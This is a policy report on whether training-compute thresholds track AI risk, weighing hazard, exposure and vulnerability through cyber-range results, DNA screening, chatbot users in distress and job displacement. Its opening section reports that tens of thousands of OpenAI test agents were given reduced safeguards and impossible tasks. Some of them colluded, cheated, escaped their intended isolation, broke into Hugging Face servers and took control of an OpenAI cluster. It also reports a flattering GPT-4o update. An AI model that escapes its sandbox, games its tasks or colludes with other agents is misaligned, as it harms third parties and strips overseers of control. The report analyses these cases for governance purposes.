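In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software and had reduced their safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. According to the accompanying technical report, the research model behind most of the activity was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only "a small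 number of OpenAI personnel" used it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible test tasks and were looking for ways to cheat.

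The agents officially had few permissions. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet, but let them install software packages from an internal service that could reach it. Flaws in that service gave the agents internet access too. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines. They also got into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal. By 19 July, they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

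The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or products.

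Hugging Face published that account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, partly because credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Each company therefore had its own evidence of the break-in, but the details of the agents' behaviour are less certain. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on records that OpenAI supplied, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

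A count of users would have included a few OpenAI employees but none of the people or systems exposed at Hugging Face. The number of agents running would have been a better warning. Even a complete list of the agents' permissions would have left out the 41 servers, since nobody had given them access. To measure a capable agent's exposure, an assessor also has to consider what the agent could reach if one of the controls failed.

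Training compute has an advantage over user counts here because it is known before anyone uses the model. A regulator could have used it to learn that OpenAI was testing a large model, but not to learn which setting was dangerous. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure, and found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers made such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

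Less serious cases also occur during testing. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Developers can also reduce this exposure before release, as OpenAI did in August when it restricted the networks and tools that Astra could use.

### When many organisations rely on one provider

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But the customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, so flights stopped and doctors postponed operations in several countries at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

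The outage was an example of correlated exposure, in which one fault reaches many organisations at once. An average can't show this. Suppose 100 clinics each use an AI service that fails on one day in 100, and different providers fail independently. The table compares three ways of buying the service.

| Arrangement | Average clinics without service per day | Chance that 10 or more are without it on a given day | Chance that all 100 are |
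|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinic has its own provider | 1 | About 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| Five providers serve 20 clinics each | 1 | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| One provider serves all 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in every row. If one clinic loses its service, its neighbours can take its urgent patients, but if all 100 lose it, there may be nowhere to send them, so the harm can be far more than 100 times as great. Compared with using one provider, using five makes a failure at ten or more clinics more likely but almost rules out a failure at all 100.

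A government could also cut off many customers at once by ordering a provider to withdraw a model. Every organisation that had built its work around that model would lose it, even though the software still worked.

Having several providers helps less if they all fail in the same situation. When Hugging Face began investigating the July break-in, it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands. The providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so having a second of these providers as a backup would not have helped. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines.

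Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

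Suppose a hospital uses one model to check another, and each is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, and they give the same wrong answer in about 0.33 percent. Now suppose the second model is wrong in half of the cases that the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time. They then give the same wrong answer in 3 percent of cases, about nine times as many, and in those cases the check falsely reassures the hospital.

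Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same design. But larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Compute helps make models larger and more accurate, so it may give some indication of this one aspect of exposure. The evidence comes mainly from test questions and from models that are now more than a year old, so it is a weak basis for predicting how today's agents would fail together in a hospital or a bank.

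### Whether costly models reach more people

A defender of compute thresholds could argue that compute tracks exposure indirectly. Frontier models are expensive to train, and their developers need customers to recover the money. On this argument, the models trained with the most compute should also have the most users.

Astra fits this pattern. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, told Fortune (2026) that it involved the company's largest training run "by far", and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has "ever broadly deployed". Restrictions on access can also be short-lived. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first limited this class of model to a handful of organisations, then released a public version less than three months later.

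But the research model in the Hugging Face incident was about as large as a commercial one and had only a few users. Developers train such models to learn from them, and may never need to sell access. The advanced cyber functions of Mythos 5.1 and Astra are also among the most expensive capabilities ever built, and their developers offer them to few people because the functions are dangerous.

A model trained with less compute can reach more people. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet in August 2025 it made GPT-5 the standard model for all ChatGPT users, including those with free accounts. It had offered GPT-4.5 only to paying customers, as a research preview, and had withdrawn it from its service for developers in July. A lower price may also lead customers to use a model more widely. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million tokens of output, according to tbreak, so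 a company that wants to sort millions of emails has good reason to use a cheaper model.

The argument from cost is therefore plausible for a developer's main commercial model, some weeks after release. It fails for models still being tested and for cheap models with many users, and it has little bearing on permissions or on how many hospitals share a provider. These are individual cases, and nobody outside the companies can check the overall pattern, because developers rarely publish a model's training compute or number of users.

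## Vulnerability: how badly people and systems can be hurt

Once a model reaches people or systems, the expected damage depends on their vulnerability. Vulnerability includes susceptibility, which is how easily contact leads to harm, and coping capacity.

Suppose an attacker has taken over one computer in a hospital, and the attack has a 0.4 chance of spreading to the patient records. If it does, the hospital needs 30 days to rebuild its systems and loses €500,000 a day.

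0.4 × 30 × €500,000 = €6 million

| Change at the hospital | Chance of spreading | Days to recover | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 30 | €6 million |
| Divides its network into separate sections | 0.2 | 30 | €3 million |
| Keeps working backups | 0.4 | 3 | €600,000 |
| Does both | 0.2 | 3 | €300,000 |

Dividing the network lowers susceptibility, and backups add coping capacity. The backups save more in this example, but only if they work, and a hospital that has never tried to restore its files doesn't know whether they do. An inspector can look for missing software updates on any working day, but coping capacity is harder to check without an emergency or a realistic drill.

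The 0.4 also applies only to an attacker of a particular skill level. Flood models use a curve that relates damage to water depth, and a network has something like it that relates damage to the attacker's skill. A stronger AI model moves the attacker further along this curve, and repairing the network changes the curve.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best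 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better a few weeks later, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

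AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had beaten it.

| Range | Model | Successful takeovers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | None |
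| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated, with nobody responding |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Automated, with nobody responding |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated, with nobody responding |

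Zero Energy's builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The network has separate zones for office work, management and research, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs software on its machines to detect attacks. But it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

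Most of these comparisons keep the network the same and change the model, so they measure hazard. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come closer to measuring vulnerability, because the same model, with the same training compute, faced two networks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a comparison in which it had the best score on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. However, it never took over the other network, Zero Energy. The two networks also differ in layout and in what the model has to achieve, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from any one defence.

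Training compute gave some warning of what attackers might soon be able to do. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's largest training run, broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network that had stopped an earlier OpenAI model every time. But nothing about Astra's training shows how many real companies have networks that secure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a better idea, because it sees how organisations run their systems. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also cautioned that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

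### How long known flaws stay open

One measure of susceptibility is how long organisations take to fix publicly known flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers the year to October 2025, found that the median time to fully patch a flaw in the catalogue was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

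Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. Moody's figures differ from Verizon's partly because Verizon counts from the day a scan detects the flaw, while Moody's counts from the day the flaw becomes public. The two companies' figures also cover different organisations.

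Organisations report fixing flaws much faster than measurements suggest. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 900 organisations, 83 percent reported fixing serious flaws within a week, including 9 percent within a day, according to SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*. Verizon's measurements suggest that even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40 percent of known exploited flaws in the first week after detection, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The survey asked about a broader set of flaws, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A regulator that wanted to measure susceptibility would do better to scan systems than to survey organisations.

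The delays grew because defenders had more flaws to fix, not because they worked more slowly. Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, in which each instance of a flaw counts separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025, 35 percent of instances were still open 28 days after the flaw entered CISA's catalogue, a backlog of about 184 million, up from 31 million. Qualys sells software for managing this work and has an interest in calling the old methods inadequate, but Verizon's analysts also doubt that people approving each repair by hand can go much faster.

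Meanwhile, attackers sped up. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its appearance in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so the first attacks come even sooner.

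Almost all these data predate Mythos Preview. They describe the condition of exposed systems when the new models arrived, which no one could have inferred from training compute.

Coping capacity is harder to observe. Verizon found that 69 percent of ransomware victims reported not paying the ransom. Many of them may have had working backups, but a victim can also refuse to pay and lose the files.

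### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, defenders closed one security gap without changing any AI model. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI protein-design tools to create altered versions of proteins of concern on a computer, and that some of the screening programs missed many of them.

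The researchers alerted the people responsible for the software before publishing and worked with them on improvements. In a second test, the improved programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the altered versions most likely to still work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could not tell how many of the undetected versions would have been harmful.

The repair reduced vulnerability but left the hazard unchanged, because the design tools were just as capable afterwards. Screening counts as part of vulnerability here because it is a defence in the supply system that a misuser has to get through, not a limit on who can use the tools. A record of every tool's training compute would have been the same before and after the repair. It would also have been a poor guide to the original gap, because specialised protein-design tools generally need much less compute than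 the largest language models.

Screening DNA orders still works when someone tampers with a model, because a DNA company can check an order whichever tool the customer used to design it. By contrast, AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training can be an effective safeguard for protein models with public weights, but may not survive fine-tuning. Screening does nothing, however, if the customer can buy from a company that doesn't screen. The laboratory trial of novices did not include obtaining materials, so it could not show how often screening would have stopped them.

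### People in distress

One of the few large-scale figures on the vulnerability of individual users comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

The 800 million measures exposure, and the 0.15 percent is the share of those people who are especially vulnerable. Neither figure measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of the 1.2 million were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and talking to it may have helped them, made no difference or made things worse. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare these people's outcomes with those of similar people who did not use a chatbot, and OpenAI's estimate does not include that comparison.

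Even as a count of vulnerable people, the figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that these conversations are rare and hard to detect. If its method wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other users, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The figure would also leave out people who are in danger but never mention it to a chatbot.

The harm a vulnerable person suffers depends on what the model does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, excessively flattering. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It acknowledged that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health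 and make them emotionally dependent on the model.

The users were much the same before and after the update, so it was the hazard that changed. Too much praise for a poem does most of them little harm, but someone who believes their family is plotting against them could be badly hurt by a model that agrees. People who tried the update before its release liked it, but an average user's approval is weak evidence that the update is safe for someone in a crisis.

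Safeguards and coping capacity can look alike. If a developer trains a model to suggest a crisis line, that is a safeguard and lowers hazard. Whether anyone answers the call depends on the crisis line's staffing, which is part of coping capacity. Training compute gives no information about staffing or about how many of the model's users are in distress.

### Who can cope with losing a job

Economists have better data on jobs. They usually call a task "exposed" if an AI system has capabilities relevant to doing it, and a job is more exposed when more of its tasks are exposed. Workers in exposed jobs will not necessarily be dismissed, because AI can also make them more productive and more in demand.

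Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, also measure how people would fare if they lost their jobs. Their index covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of American workers. It combines workers' readily available savings, how easily their skills transfer to other occupations, the density of their local job markets, and the share who are 55 or older. They chose these factors because earlier research links them to how people fare after a layoff. One study they cite found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find a new job than those aged 35 to 44.

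| Workers in the most exposed quarter | Number |
|---|---|
| Adaptive capacity above the median | 26.5 million |
| Below the median, but not in the lowest quarter | 4.5 million |
| Adaptive capacity in the lowest quarter | 6.1 million |
| Total | 37.1 million |

Many of the 37.1 million highly exposed workers are managers and professionals with savings and transferable skills. About 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter for capacity to adapt, and they work mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. If capacity were unrelated to exposure, that number would be about 9.3 million. Exposure and capacity to adapt have a correlation of 0.502, so multiplying average exposure by average vulnerability would overestimate the harm. This is the opposite of the error in the careless guards example, where multiplying averages underestimated the risk.

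Manning and Aguirre call occupations "vulnerable" only if they combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt. In this report, vulnerability means only the low capacity to adapt. A shop assistant with no savings is equally vulnerable to losing a job whether or not AI is likely to be the cause.

The index scores whole occupations, so a secretary with a year's savings gets the same score as one with none. A deeper problem is that much of the research on recovery from layoffs concerns people who lost their jobs while other employers were still hiring. If AI reduces many kinds of office work at once, a clerk's skills may transfer only to other jobs that are disappearing. Manning and Aguirre partly allow for this by giving more weight to occupations that the government expects to grow, but this adjustment depends on the accuracy of those forecasts.

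Training compute is somewhat relevant to the exposure half of this analysis, because more capable models can do more tasks, but it is unrelated to the factors that affect a typist's vulnerability, such as age, savings and town.

### Adapting society instead of the model

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) brought together these kinds of defence. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and final impact, and sort protective measures by the stage at which they act. Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secret documents.

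| Measure | Example | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Hazard |
| Diffusion | Release the model gradually | Exposure |
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Exposure |
| Avoidance | Threaten criminals with credible punishment | Hazard, because fewer people attempt misuse |
| Defence | Teach staff to recognise suspicious emails | Vulnerability (susceptibility) |
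| Remedy | Keep some false documents on the server to mislead the thief | Vulnerability (coping capacity) |

Their scheme does not include the factors in the last column. Only the last four rows are adaptation, and two of those do not lower vulnerability, so adaptation covers more than reducing vulnerability. It also applies outside computing. For AI-generated election propaganda, they list identity checks on social media as avoidance, public awareness campaigns as defence, and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election as remedy.

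Bernardi and colleagues argue that measures aimed at models will become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government cannot easily supervise a growing number of small developers. Restrictions on models also block legitimate uses, since a filter that stops a bioterrorist from asking about viruses may also stop a medical student.

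The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Companies have taught their staff about phishing for years, but a society has far fewer ways to adapt to a new pandemic in the time available. Bernardi and colleagues use their examples to illustrate the scheme and don't claim that the particular measures would work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current efforts to make society more resilient to AI to be "uneven and largely untested". Governments have begun to fund them. The UK has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports a much smaller fund, of £2.4 million, to help small businesses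 pay for basic security certification.

### When the same model helps both sides

One objection to separating vulnerability from hazard is that a model able to find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so releasing it changes both factors at once. If so, an analyst can't hold vulnerability fixed and ask what a more capable model would do.

Defenders also use frontier models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which is worth more than $100 million according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic says the model found thousands of zero-day flaws, which the software's makers did not know about or had not yet fixed, as Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) explains. Two British pilot schemes used frontier models to help find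 and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI also tried several models on its own research platform, and each found something worth fixing.

Someone still has to repair a flaw after it is found. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes programmes for reporting flaws that shut down because they could not keep up with the reports. A published repair protects those who install it, but it can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong, so anyone who delays may be in more danger than before it came out. Daniel Shechter, who runs the security company Miggo, told SC Media that one of his researchers had used an AI model to turn a newly published repair into a working attack in an hour, for about $10. His company sells protection against such attacks, but working backwards from a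 repair to an attack is an old method.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A bank and a clinic use the same software, which has 100 undiscovered flaws. Without AI, attackers would find 10 of them in a year. A new model lets attackers find 80, but defenders get it first. By the time attackers have it, the bank has repaired 95 of the flaws and the clinic has repaired 40. In this example, attackers are as likely to find a repaired flaw as an open one.

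| Organisation | Flaws still open | Open flaws that attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, before the model | 100 | 10 |
| Bank, after the model | 5 | 4 |
| Clinic, after the model | 60 | 48 |

The bank is safer than it was before the model existed, but the clinic is in almost five times as much danger. An organisation would have to repair 87.5 percent of the flaws in time to be no worse off than before. According to techUK, the NCSC expects this kind of divide, with well-resourced organisations gaining most from AI-enabled defence while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets.

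The longer attackers lack access to the best models, the more time defenders have to fix flaws. In July 2026, AISI found that models with public weights were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. According to Moody's figures, organisations take a median of 107 days, or about three and a half months, to fix a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. At that rate, nearly half of such flaws would still be open after a four-month head start, even if software makers had published every fix on the first day.

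The objection is therefore correct about cybersecurity over any period long enough for people to react. An analyst can still hold vulnerability fixed to calculate the risk on a given day, but must re-estimate it for each group as repairs and attacks proceed. Estimates for company networks go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC advised organisations after the Zero Energy results to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to repair flaws within hours instead of days. The link between hazard and vulnerability is weaker in other areas. A new model does not make a clerk older or move her to a smaller town, although a long spell without work would use up her savings.

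## How much of the total risk compute can stand for

A regulator who knows only a model's training compute knows something about its hazard, less about its exposure and next to nothing about the vulnerability of the people and systems it reaches. How well compute predicts total risk depends on how much each factor varies between models and whether the factors rise and fall together. Nobody has measured either, but a calculation with invented numbers can still show what matters most.

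### A sum of logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the three-factor product into a sum:

log risk = log hazard + log exposure + log vulnerability

With base-10 logarithms, making any factor ten times as large adds 1 to log risk. This excludes models that reach nobody, because zero has no logarithm. The variance of each term, its average squared distance from the mean, measures how much it differs between models. The square of the correlation between log compute and log risk is the share of the variance in log risk that compute "explains", which means only that compute helps to predict risk.

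Suppose each of the three terms has a variance of 1, and put log compute on a scale where its variance is also 1. Suppose too that the terms are related to one another only through compute, so that among models trained with the same compute, the more hazardous ones have neither more users nor fewer. Compute has a correlation of 0.9 with log hazard, which is generous, b with log exposure, and zero with log vulnerability. Then:

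covariance of log compute and log risk = 0.9 + b + 0

variance of log risk = 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × (0.9 × b) = 3 + 1.8b

share explained = (0.9 + b)² / (3 + 1.8b)

With every variance set to 1, each term's covariance equals its correlation, so the three correlations add. The extra 1.8b appears because hazard and exposure have a correlation of 0.9 × b when compute is their only link, and a sum varies more when its parts rise together.

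| Correlation of compute with log exposure | Share of variation in log risk explained | Part of the riskiest tenth of models that is also in the top tenth by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 / 3 = 27% | About a third |
| 0.5 | 1.96 / 3.9 ≈ 50% | Almost half |
| −0.5 | 0.16 / 2.1 ≈ 8% | About a fifth |

In the first row, compute explains 81 percent of the variation in hazard but only 27 percent of the variation in risk, because risk also depends on two other factors that vary just as much and are unrelated to compute. In the second row, expensive models have more users. In the third, developers hold back their strongest models, so high hazard tends to go with low exposure and the two partly cancel. At a correlation of −0.9, they would cancel completely and compute would not predict risk at all.

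A legal trigger, however, only has to sort models into those that need a closer look and those that don't, without estimating the risk of each. The last column of the table shows how well compute does this, assuming that the logarithms follow bell curves and that the regulator picks the tenth of models with the most compute. Picking at random would find a tenth of the riskiest models, and even in the worst row, picking by compute finds about twice as many. It would also find about two-thirds of the most hazardous tenth.

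The real values are unknown, and some of the assumptions are certainly wrong. Some models have a few dozen users and others have hundreds of millions, so exposure may vary far more than hazard does. If the typical spread of log exposure were twice that of log hazard, the variance of log exposure would be 4, and the share in the first row would fall to 0.81 / 6, or 13.5 percent. The factors are also linked in ways that don't involve compute. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of what it can do, and would presumably have done so however much compute its training had used.

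### Checking the 0.9

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested how closely training compute follows capability, using the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They divided the differences in scores into parts due to compute, release date, developer and everything else. Compute explained 32 percent of the differences across all the models and 45 percent among those from major developers. Replacing 0.81 in the first row of the table with these figures gives about 11 and 15 percent. The substitution is rough because it treats a test score as if it were hazard.

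At the frontier, by contrast, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best-scoring models' performance. This result comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, the top one early in the period (Llama 2 70B) and the top one at the end (GPT-4.5). The data also stop in March 2025, so they leave out GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

Mertens and colleagues also found that developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each operation as models at the 10th. The gap was 186-fold on a test of difficult mathematics, perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics. Efficiency may vary as widely in hacking or biology.

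But training compute also varies enormously, with models at the 95th percentile using about 1,300 times as much as models at the 5th. A threshold is therefore good enough only as a coarse filter. It can fairly reliably separate a model trained with 10^22 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but a model just under 10^25 may easily be more capable than one just over it.

### The case for compute

The fullest defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), relies mainly on practical arguments and does not depend on a close link between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They point out that the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk are all imperfect, and that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how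 well society copes with attacks and failures.

Developers can estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, because they plan such runs carefully and may need tens of thousands of chips. This gives them time to protect the weights from theft while the model is still in training. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. A cloud company, for example, knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

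Compute is also hard to fake. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills and still keep those skills. Finally, training costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips at 2024 prices would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, so a threshold at those levels would not cover universities and most small companies.

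They compared compute with ten other metrics, three of which appear below alongside it. The ratings are their own first judgements.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Ease of checking from outside | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Medium | No |
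| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

The metrics that track risk most closely are harder to measure or become available later. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should match the strength of a duty to the quality of the metric that triggers it. Passing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government and examine the model, and the results should then determine most of the precautions. Other regulators already work in stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

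The AI Act partly follows this pattern. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to show the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. But crossing the threshold also brings duties beyond examination, to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler think the Act's codes of practice should base those duties on the test results.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the thresholds governments had written were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but had neglected the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the existing rules.

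Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score of any model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons set new models against old ones and measure size by parameters, though a small model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than its size suggests. Heim and Koessler answer that methods improve gradually, so a government has time to adjust the threshold. The figures from Mertens and colleagues partly support both sides, because compute was a weak guide across all models but a much stronger one at the top, where the thresholds are.

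Hooker's objection to the choice of numbers was stronger. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Heim and Koessler accept that the uncertainty is high, but see it as a reason to examine models. They argue that regulators should set the threshold relative to the frontier, the largest training runs of the day. A threshold above the frontier covers only models trained with more compute than any before them. Setting it below the frontier adds a margin of safety, but means examining many harmless models.

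That defence works only if the threshold moves. In mid-2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, and Hooker worried that such a threshold would be decorative. A fixed threshold is now more likely to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists as an advantage of thresholds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. A fixed threshold will lose that advantage as more models exceed it.

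It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because the same capability then takes less compute, but they also let more small developers reach any given level of capability. Evidence that large models are safer than people feared would be a reason to raise it, and so would stronger defences in society. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware doesn't make any model more dangerous, and that the Act's guidance ignores changes in how well society can cope. The Commission therefore has guidance on adjusting the threshold for changes in hazard but not in vulnerability.

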